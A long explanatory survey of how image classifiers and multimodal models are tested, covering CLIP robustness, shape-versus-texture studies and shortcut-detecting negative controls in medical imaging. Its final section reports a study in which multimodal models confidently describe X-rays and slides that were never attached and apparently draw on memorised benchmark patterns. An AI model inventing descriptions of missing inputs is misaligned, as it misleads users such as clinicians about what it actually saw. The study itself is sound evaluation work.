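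CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet model in its training method, its use of text, and the number and variety of its training images, any of which might explain the result. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) rules out the number of images. Adding more images of the same kind raises ImageNet accuracy but moves a model along the line, not above it. The training method is not enough either, because *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP-type models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet pictures with accompanying text, show no special robustness. This leaves the kind of image in the training data. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) likewise found that the source of the training data strongly affects effective robustness, especially in zero-shot use.

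Varied training data could help by teaching a model something general about objects that carries over to unfamiliar kinds of picture, or simply by including pictures much like those in the test. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, outsiders have to rely on the company's own analysis of how far those images overlap with the test sets.

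Researchers have trained CLIP-type models on LAION, an openly documented collection of web images with text. Before training, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed the LAION images that most resembled those in the test sets from other sources and conditions. Accuracy fell on some of these sets but stayed high overall, which means that close matches between training and test images could not fully explain the models' accuracy.

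A follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed a whole kind of image from its training data. It compared a model trained only on natural photographs from LAION with one trained on renditions. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the photograph-only model's effective robustness was much lower and much closer to that of an ordinary ImageNet model. On test sets of natural photographs, the choice of training images made hardly any difference.

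CLIP's advantage on drawings therefore depends heavily on the drawings in its training data. A model trained on cartoons can still recognise them, so the claim that CLIP recognises cartoon lighthouses may be sound, but the claim that it can handle kinds of image absent from its training data is much weaker. The LAION experiments do not show what raises CLIP's scores on other natural photographs.

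The choice of baseline also favours CLIP, because ordinary ImageNet models owe part of their standard score to learning ImageNet's labelling conventions, and zero-shot CLIP does not. If a CLIP model and an ordinary one have equal ImageNet scores, CLIP may be better at recognition, in which case the measure will count part of that difference as robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* makes the related point that it is natural to call a test set "in-distribution" when it comes from the same source as the model's training data, which is true of ImageNet for ordinary models but not for CLIP.

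CLIP's advantage is also narrower than the word "robust" suggests. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed the advantage for natural distribution shifts, but CLIP generally did no better than comparable standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

### Test sets made from one model's mistakes

ImageNet-A, another of the seven test sets in the CLIP comparison, contains only natural photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Selecting images this way makes the test set hard, but also biases it against models that resemble ResNet-50.

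In an invented example, three models each classify 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the test's makers keep only the 200 that the first model got wrong. The first model therefore scores zero on the test. The second model has a similar design and shares 150 of those errors, so it gets 50 right and scores 25%. The third model works differently and shares only 60 of the errors, so it scores 70%. All three are equally accurate on the full collection, and using a different model to select the photographs would have changed the ranking.

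ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. Ordinary ImageNet networks have much in common with ResNet-50, while CLIP was trained on different images with a different method. CLIP's large lead on ImageNet-A is therefore partly due to its making different mistakes from ResNet-50. An average over several test sets that include ImageNet-A has the same bias. It would be fairer to select hard pictures without using any model's answers, or to select them using many dissimilar models and report results for each selection separately.

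### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models with the same design, training images and test score can also perform differently on images from new sources or conditions. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call the underlying problem underspecification, meaning that the training and test data do not contain enough information to single out the model that will work elsewhere. On the invented farm photographs, a network that detects grass and one that detects cows could both score 95%. Training might produce either one, depending on chance details such as the random starting weights.

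Koh and colleagues trained each WILDS model several times and found that scores varied less between runs than earlier work had led them to expect. Excluding two text datasets, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data. They suggest this may be because their training sets covered many sources and because they chose settings using a separate set of shifted images, which gives developers some indication of how a model performs on images from new sources. The tumour classifier was less stable, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the new hospital, so a single training run could easily make a method look several points better or worse there than it is.

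### Choosing a model for wildlife images

Researchers often take ImageNet accuracy as a general guide to how good a model is. Stevens (2025) tested this for ecology in *BioBench*, using 46 pretrained models and nine tasks, including naming species in camera-trap photographs, classifying plankton in microscope images and identifying individual beluga whales. Stevens kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features.

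ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average BioBench scores, with a 95% interval of 20% to 58%. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55, and it was 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet but averaged 41.7 and 36.9 on BioBench. BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-type model for biology, equalled DINOv2's BioBench average but scored 80.0% on ImageNet.

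Stevens concludes that when two of the stronger models are compared, the one with higher ImageNet accuracy is worse on BioBench about 30% of the time. This figure comes from the formula ½(1 − ρ), where ρ is the rank correlation. The formula is exact for Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs appear in the same order in both rankings, but Stevens used Spearman's. Kendall's value is usually smaller, so the true share is probably somewhat above 30%. The apparent decline in correlation, from 0.55 for all models to 0.42 for the stronger ones, is less certain. The interval for the stronger models runs from 0.15 to 0.65, and leaving out the weaker models narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation anyway.

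ImageNet accuracy was still somewhat useful, since SigLIP 2 had both the highest ImageNet score and the highest BioBench average. BioBench scores understate what a developer can achieve by retraining a whole network for one task. On the camera-trap task, the best fixed model in Stevens's summary scored 30.5, while the best published specialist system scored 66.7.

A benchmark can use scientific images and still be uninformative. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* compared leading methods for microscopy images with deliberately simple alternatives, including untrained networks. The simple alternatives did about as well in a considerable share of the tests, so a good score on those tests was little evidence that a model had learned any biology.

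O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, that a finite test set can never capture all the variation in an open-ended task. They also argue that most, if not all, current measures of how well models transfer can be severely misleading outside tightly limited settings. The article presents no new data. One of its examples is a camera-trap classifier whose accuracy fell from about 97% to as low as 36% on images from other projects.

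The figures come from Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, who trained the classifier on images from 18 studies in ten American states. It scored 96.8% on a random tenth of the images that they had held back. They then tried four outside collections:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held back from the 18 training studies | 96.8% |
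| Saskatchewan, Canada | 91.3% |
| Caltech Camera Traps, United States | 56.2% |
| ENA24, United States | 50.7% |
| Missouri, United States | 36.3% |

The 36% is the worst of four results, and the best is above 90%. This spread supports O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's main point better than the low figure alone, because a user could not have predicted from the 96.8% which of these results to expect. A second model, which had the easier task of separating pictures with animals from empty ones, did much better, scoring between 90.6% and 94.1% on collections from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. Tabak and colleagues also found that accuracy on outside images rose as they added studies to the training set, so performance on new sources can improve even if no test set covers every case.

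O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which an accuracy figure should hold. They also want papers to link to online tools where readers can try a model on their own labelled pictures. Testing on local pictures shows more directly than any general benchmark how well a model works for a particular user, although someone still has to label enough of those pictures, including ones of rare species.

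Rare species are also a problem for multimodal models. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species that occur in Colombia. The photographs came from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife pictures. Accuracy depended strongly on how many photographs of a species were on the site. For species near the bottom tenth by that count, accuracy estimated from fitted curves was 41% for mammals and 6–12% for most other groups. The count is only a stand-in for the model's training data, which OpenAI does not disclose. The prompt also required a species name for every picture, even when the model was unsure, so the results do not show how accurate it would be if it could leave difficult animals to an expert.

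## Changing one visual cue at a time

To find out which features of a picture a classifier uses, researchers alter one property, such as texture, outline or background, and keep everything else as constant as they can. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital or on drawings does not identify those features. Psychologists study human vision in much the same way, so many of these experiments also test people on the same pictures.

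Much of this work concerns whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. These networks, which include AlexNet and ResNet-50, pass the same small filters over every part of a picture and combine the results over larger and larger areas. Many researchers assumed that the early steps find edges and the later ones assemble them into parts and whole objects. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) supported this view in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They found that networks trained only to name objects in photographs became sensitive to shape and could account for people's shape judgements on several standard sets of pictures.

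### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely on shape or texture by making the two cues conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping the first picture's layout. One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50's top label for it was "Indian elephant".

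The team started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, since a network's answer to a mixed picture means little if it cannot recognise the original object and texture. They then combined every shape category with every texture category five times, which gave 1,280 pictures. They excluded from the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.

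Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team translated ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. The result is a single score:

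shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored far lower, with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten more people, told to ignore the textures, answered almost exactly like the first group. Another ten, told to ignore the shapes, still gave many shape answers.

The formula leaves out every answer that names neither category. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the mixed pictures were hard for both people and networks. Suppose one network names the shape in 220 of the 1,200 pictures and the texture in 780, while another names the shape in 22 and the texture in 78. Both have a shape bias of 22%, but the second network recognised the shape or texture in only 100 pictures, compared with 1,000 for the first. A shape-bias score is therefore hard to interpret without the share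 of pictures it is based on.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original images. The researchers concluded that the texture bias came from the training data rather than the network's design.

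The second half of the paper's title, *increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness*, has weaker support. The network with the 81% shape bias handled most of the distortions in the team's own tests better than the standard network did. But on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged pictures, it scored 77.3 against the standard network's 76.7, where lower is better. It also classified only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A third network, trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures, did improve on ImageNet-C, to 69.3, but this may be because its training pictures were more varied rather than because it relied more on shape. Later work that Burgert and colleagues cite supports this explanation, finding that repainting can improve robustness independently of shape bias and that shape bias does not reliably predict how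 well a network handles new kinds of image.

### Objections to the mixed pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict experiment.

One objection to images made by style transfer is that their "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline, so a boat repainted with chairs contains recognisable bits of chair. Geirhos and colleagues had built the textures for many man-made objects from pictures of numerous copies, such as rows of bottles, and acknowledged that a texture can contain small shapes.

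Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A network that adds up evidence from every part of the picture therefore gets more evidence for the texture. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives this objection some support. They cut textures to the silhouettes of other objects and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias became less pronounced. (They considered these pictures much harder to interpret.)

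The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards the shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but it included no pictures with conflicting cues, so it does not show how much the icons mattered.

### Suppressing one cue

Burgert and colleagues also question whether conflict is the right test. A cue can win a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if the network could do without it in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left:

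relative accuracy = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on the originals

A bilateral filter weakened texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges. Converting the pictures to greyscale weakened colour. Cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them disrupted shape. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline ("global shape") but leaves large parts intact, whereas a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts ("local shape"). Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories, and each person saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives relative accuracy for people and for some of the networks.

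| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed from the pictures, but only 28% when local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. The network's design alone does not determine this dependence, since a newer training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the 6 × 6 pictures. EfficientNet, however, still scored only 24% with newer training.

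The difference between 80% and 28% probably exaggerates how much more the network depends on local shape than on texture, because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured both on 800 ImageNet pictures and found that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing would have removed more texture, but it would also have blurred the edges. Shuffling creates new edges where the squares meet, which could confuse a network that has never seen such edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They add that some training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble shuffling, so part of the newer ResNet-50's advantage may come from familiarity with blocky pictures.

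Suppression also fails to reveal the use of cues that can substitute for each other. If a network can identify a zebra from either its stripes or its outline, removing one of them doesn't lower accuracy, even if the network normally uses both. A high relative accuracy shows that the network can work without a cue, while a cue-conflict test shows which cue determines the answer when two cues indicate different classes. The same network can keep 80% of its usual accuracy when texture is weakened and still classify a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant.

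### What remains of the texture claim

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more than *global* shape, and Burgert and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 lost little when they disrupted global shape. Both sets of results fit a network that identifies objects mainly from small details. The papers differ over whether to call those details texture or local shape, which can be hard to tell apart, as the pictures of massed bottles show. Burgert and colleagues also argue against an "inherent" texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to training data.

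BagNet is a restricted network that can use only small patches of a picture and has no information about how distant patches fit together. Geirhos and colleagues report that a version limited to patches 33 pixels wide had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches are therefore enough to do well on ImageNet, but this doesn't prove that ResNet-50 uses them in the same way. The 6 × 6 shuffle, which has patches of a similar size, suggests that ResNet-50 also needs them to be in roughly the right places.

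Texture matters for finer distinctions. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy with weakened texture was 62%, compared with 80% for 16 broad categories. With disrupted local shape, it was 24%. The network depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of classes. It depended unusually little on local shape for some classes, including corn, zebra and spider's web.

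How much a network depends on each cue also varies with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical datasets and five sets of satellite and aerial pictures. The medical networks generally depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none, and the satellite networks depended more on texture. Texture is much of what distinguishes farmland from a residential area from above, so using it is consistent with a claim to recognise land use. Colour in a photograph of tissue can reflect disease, but it can also reflect the laboratory's stain, so a developer who finds that a classifier depends on colour should test it on slides from other laboratories.

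### Silhouettes, glass animals and scrambled parts

Other research tests directly whether networks can use an object's overall shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) gave AlexNet and VGG-19 several kinds of picture that people recognise easily. The table shows the top-5 results for VGG-19, the better of the two.

| Pictures | Correct |
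|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 2 of 20 |
| Line outlines | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 20 of 40 |
| Red silhouettes on white | 9 of 40 |
| White silhouettes on black | 7 of 40 |

VGG-19 must have used some information about shape to name half of the black silhouettes, since nothing else in them distinguishes one object from another. But a network that recognised overall shape should not have lost more than half of its correct answers when the silhouettes changed colour. Some of its mistakes suggest that it was using straight edges. Its labels for a simplified bear made mostly of straight lines included "warplane" and "stretcher", which also have straight edges.

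Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and altered each in two ways. In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. People who saw the pictures for one second named 23% of them correctly. In the other version, they kept the overall shape but gave it a jagged edge. VGG-19 failed on all six, while people named 92% correctly.

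This striking reversal comes from only six pictures and one network, which was already old in 2018. The scoring also favours the conclusion slightly, because someone who says a heap of camel parts is not a camel has arguably understood the picture better than a network that labels it "camel". Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, extended the idea to a dataset of animal silhouettes. They disrupted the arrangement of each animal while keeping its local features, and concluded that the networks lack people's sensitivity to how the parts fit together.

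The difference persists in newer networks. In September 2026 Biyu He's group at New York University published a study in *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 networks. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the group altered 240 pictures to produce plain silhouettes, patches of texture without an outline, and arrangements of many small objects that kept the inner details but destroyed the outline. No network matched people's pattern of results across all conditions, and the networks did consistently worse than people when they had only the silhouette. When the group filled outlines of animals and objects with small crosses, people still recognised them easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* also reports that no model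 fully reproduced human recognition. Neither news report gives accuracy figures, so the size of the difference cannot be judged from them.

### Recognising an object from fragments

People can recognise a drawing of a pan even when most of the line is missing, because they join the remaining fragments into a contour. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025). They reduced pictures of 48 objects from 12 categories to contours, then replaced the contours with separate dots or short line segments. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum. With 12 possible answers, guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

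The team tested the networks in two ways. In the zero-shot test, they translated a network's ordinary ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. In the other, they trained a new last step on the network's features, using 120 fragmented pictures for each level of fragmentation. They then fitted curves of the form

accuracy = a + b × ln(percentage of fragments)

where b measures how much each group gains from extra fragments. For people b was 0.29, for the networks with a new last step 0.09, and for the zero-shot networks 0.04. The published curves give roughly these accuracies:

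| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a new last step | Zero-shot networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

With very few fragments, people did no better than the networks with a new last step. As fragments were added, people improved far more than those networks did. Most people and networks did well on the complete contours and on the original colour photographs, so unfamiliarity with the objects cannot explain the result.

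Training set size was the best predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.81 across all the networks. GPT-4o was by far the best zero-shot model and performed almost as well as people. The team trained about half of the 1,038 networks itself, mostly with little data or computing power. These networks are useful for studying the effect of training data, but including them makes it less informative about the classifiers people actually use that most of the networks barely beat chance.

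People also did better with line segments than with dots, since segments show the direction of the contour. The networks also tended to do better with segments, and this tendency grew with the size of the training set. When Lonnqvist and colleagues trained networks to join contours, the networks' shape bias rose above that of networks trained specifically to use shape.

Other recent work also suggests that training determines much of what a network can do with shape. Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models that learn to discriminate face geometry*, found that networks trained on photographs of faces could hardly recognise faces from geometry alone, while networks trained on textureless faces readily recognised textured ones. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026)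 report that networks trained on sequences of views of a scene match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. The failures of AlexNet and VGG-19 are therefore good evidence about networks trained on ImageNet labels, but not about neural networks in general.

### Changing the background or the viewpoint

A background swap tests for shortcuts such as the grass in the farm photographs. The tester cuts out the cow and pastes it onto a beach. Pasting can leave odd edges and mismatched lighting, so a wrong answer may be due to the pasting rather than the beach. A good test also includes cows pasted onto a different meadow. Suppose a classifier finds 95 of 100 cows in the original photographs, 90 on a different meadow and 40 on a beach. Pasting accounts for about 5 of the 55 additional misses, and the change of background for about 50.

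ObjectNet is a demanding test because it varied background, rotation and viewpoint together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. A tester can study pose separately by turning a three-dimensional computer model of an object and leaving everything else unchanged. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) uses such models to produce 120,000 pictures of objects with substituted textures, seen from many viewpoints. Earlier tests of shape had mostly used the outer contour, but shading, shadows and inner contours also convey shape, especially from an unusual angle. A network that fails on flat silhouettes might still be able to use these cues.

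### Fair comparisons between people and machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied a distinction from linguistics to these comparisons. It separates performance, which is what a person or machine does on a particular test, from competence, the underlying ability. Just as a person can see differences between dog breeds without knowing their names, a network may have useful information about shape that does not show in its ImageNet labels. Baker and colleagues call this the "latency problem" and caution that a network's dependence on texture does not prove that it has no information about shape.

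In the contour experiment, a new last step raised the networks' accuracy with all the fragments present from about 15% to 44%, though the underlying features had not changed. The networks still did worse than people, so the labels explain only part of the difference. The 120 training pictures also complicate the comparison, because the people had no such training with the same categories. But the people could have learned along the way, since they saw the pictures in order from the fewest fragments to the most, and the team tested ten more people to check whether this affected the results.

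The scoring rule can matter just as much. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, a rule that has no close equivalent for people. When they instead took the category with the highest probability as the network's answer, the standard ResNet-50's score on the 6 × 6 pictures rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost the same as people's 76%. The order of the cues hardly changed, so the main conclusion about local shape holds under both rules, but a claim that people are much better than the best convolutional network at this task would not.

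The choice of pictures can also favour one side. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which probably raised the ResNet-50s' scores on the originals and made their losses look larger. Viewing time also affects results. Showing a picture briefly and then showing noise is meant to make human vision more like a single pass through a network, but in everyday life people can look at photographs for longer. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, unlimited time raised people's accuracy on the scrambled objects from 23% to 37%.

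Funke and colleagues (2021) drew up a set of checks for such studies. These include matching the conditions for people and machines and testing whether a model's apparent ability extends to variations of the task. They also warn against assuming that a machine that succeeds at a task solved it as a person would. In one of their experiments, as Lonnqvist and colleagues describe it, they trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish closed contours from open ones. The network did well on pictures like those it had trained on but generalised very badly to others. The original score alone would have suggested that it had learned what a closed contour is.

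### Do they make the same mistakes?

Error consistency measures how far the successes and failures of two classifiers coincide, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here "agreement" means that both are right or both are wrong about a picture, even if their wrong answers differ. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

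p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose a person is right on 90% of pictures and a network on 80%. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they agree on 80% of the pictures, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Kappa is low because most of the raw agreement follows from both being right most of the time.

The same calculation can be applied to the trained annotator and GoogLeNet in the original ImageNet comparison. Their observed agreement on the 1,500 pictures was about 92.1%, and the agreement expected by chance was 88.8%, which gives a kappa of about 0.30. They mostly failed on different pictures, but they shared more errors than chance would produce.

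A kappa of 0 means that the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they coincide less often. Kappa can reach its maximum of 1 only when the two accuracies are equal. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, agreement cannot exceed 90%, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.62. Comparing kappas between pairs with very different accuracies can therefore be misleading.

Estimating kappa precisely also requires many pictures. In the example above, its 95% margin of error would be roughly 0.30 with 100 pictures and 0.10 with 1,000. Lonnqvist and colleagues had only 48 objects per condition and compared accuracies instead, partly because error consistency can require hundreds of trials per condition.

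A high kappa would still not prove that a network sees as people do, since both may get a picture wrong simply because it is blurred. A low kappa is more informative, provided there are enough pictures and people agree reasonably well with each other, because it shows that equal accuracy does not make the network a substitute for a person on individual pictures. Lonnqvist and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 52 models in which those trained on the most data made the most human-like and least idiosyncratic errors.

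## Removing the evidence the classifier is said to use

A classifier that recognises cows should not be able to tell which pictures contained a cow once every trace of the animal is removed. In a negative control, the tester removes the evidence the classifier is said to use, keeps the original labels and runs the test as usual. A classifier that relies only on that evidence should then do no better than chance. If it still scores well, something else in the data is correlated with the labels.

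For accuracy, the chance level depends on how common each label is. Medical studies therefore often use AUC, for which it is always 0.5.

Testers can remove the evidence from only the test images and run the trained classifier on them to see whether it depends on that evidence. They can also remove the evidence from the training images and train a new network. If the new network succeeds, the collection contains other clues to the label. A network trained on whole images may therefore have used those clues to score well on the collection, although this result does not prove that it did.

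### Chest X-rays without lungs

In early 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Few COVID-19 X-rays were public, so most teams took them from a single online repository and added healthy or pneumonia cases from other collections. One team combined 50 COVID-19 images from the repository with 50 healthy images from a collection of children's X-rays and reported 98% accuracy. A network could have achieved this by telling the two collections apart, without detecting any disease.

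Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how well a classifier could identify the source of an X-ray with most of the lungs hidden. They scaled images from the COVID-19 repository and three other collections so that the shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet on these images to name the collection each one came from. Its AUC was between 0.93 and 0.99 for distinguishing the COVID-19 repository from the others, and 0.999 for the other pairs. The results barely changed when they evened out the contrast, trimmed the images to similar proportions and used a smaller square.

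The black square left some lung visible at the edges, so a little evidence of disease may have remained. That is unlikely to explain how AlexNet almost perfectly separated the three collections that contained no COVID-19 images. Despite its high AUC, AlexNet assigned only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images to the right collection.

Maguolo and Nanni then trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, again with the lungs covered, but took the non-COVID test images from a collection left out of training. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on the collection. The 0.36 came from the children's X-rays, which looked so unlike the other healthy and pneumonia images that the network misclassified them as COVID-19. Its earlier success had depended largely on training on images from every collection. For comparison, they mention a team that gathered its own 250 COVID-19 and 250 healthy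 training images and reached an AUC of only 0.80 with the lungs visible.

*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) reports that Dhar and Shamir (2021) trained networks only on small patches of background, cut from the images in several standard datasets so that no part of the subject was visible. These included lung scans of COVID-19 patients, photographs of faces and photographs of household objects. The results suggested that accuracy figures for all the datasets might be biased. Even blank background can differ between classes in lighting, sensor noise or file compression.

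Covering part of an image cannot expose a shortcut in the part left visible. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites networks that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a network that detects the tube finds patients who have already been diagnosed. *Mask of Truth* compared several ways of masking medical images and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in the scores for detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye. It warns that the eye photographs could still contain a shortcut in the part of the eye that doctors examine.

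Another option is to add evidence. *RoentMod* describes a program that paints signs of one disease into a healthy chest X-ray. Existing classifiers also predicted higher probabilities of other diseases when tested on the altered images. The classifiers may have learned a shortcut by linking diseases that often occur together in the training data, but the program may also have painted in signs that several diseases share.

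### Beer drinking and knee X-rays

A tester can also leave the images unchanged and choose a label that the images could not plausibly reveal. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. NYU reports that the study used thousands of X-rays and that the networks were highly accurate, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls their accuracy for beans "moderate". Either result would matter in a negative control like this one, because any accuracy reliably above chance needs an explanation.

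Hill and colleagues attribute the result to shortcuts, so the predictions may not have been due to chance. Diet may vary with age, sex or the clinic a patient attends, and any of these could leave traces in an X-ray. The result therefore does not show that beer affects the knee in a way that only a network can see. A network could also use age, sex or clinic to predict a real disease, so the same doubt applies to those predictions.

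### Questions about missing pictures

With multimodal models, the tester can ask the question and leave out the picture. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without any pictures attached. A sound model would point out that the picture is missing. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. When given the same question about the tissue on a slide that was not attached, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

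Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. A mirage is dangerous in itself because an upload can fail without anyone noticing. The researchers found fewer mirages in the makers' own chat apps than when they sent questions directly to the models through a programming interface. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%.

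They then tested four models on six benchmarks of questions about pictures or videos, three of them medical or biological. Each model answered every question twice with the same prompt, once with the images and once without. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was generally highest on the medical ones.

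A model can answer such a question without the picture for several reasons. The question may describe the patient's symptoms, or the wrong options may be implausible. The question may have been in the training data, since the benchmarks are public. The prompts named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found that naming it alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the two benchmarks they checked. They suggest that models learn patterns specific to particular benchmarks and may have memorised some of the questions.

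Asadi and colleagues tested how much the wording of a benchmark's questions reveals about the answers. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters (weights) on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model can outscore radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray. It does not show that the larger models ignored the X-rays, because the small model had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own questions.

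Benchmark makers often look for questions that need no picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and it scored lower on all three than when the picture was missing but the prompt didn't mention it. On one benchmark with 30 subjects, the instruction to guess lowered its score in 23 and raised it in five. Such screening may therefore miss many questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

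Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if a picture were present draws on patterns that it does not use when it is told the picture is missing and asked to guess. They concede that this is an inference. The prompt that mentioned the missing picture also asked GPT-5.1 to write down its reasons, so that mention was not the only difference between the two prompts.

### Correcting the mirage score for chance

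Asadi and colleagues summarise each result as a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Suppose a model answers 45% of four-option questions correctly without images and 60% with them. Its mirage score is 45/60, or 0.75, which suggests that three quarters of its performance needs no images. But random guessing would already give 25%. Subtracting this from both figures leaves

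(45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 0.57

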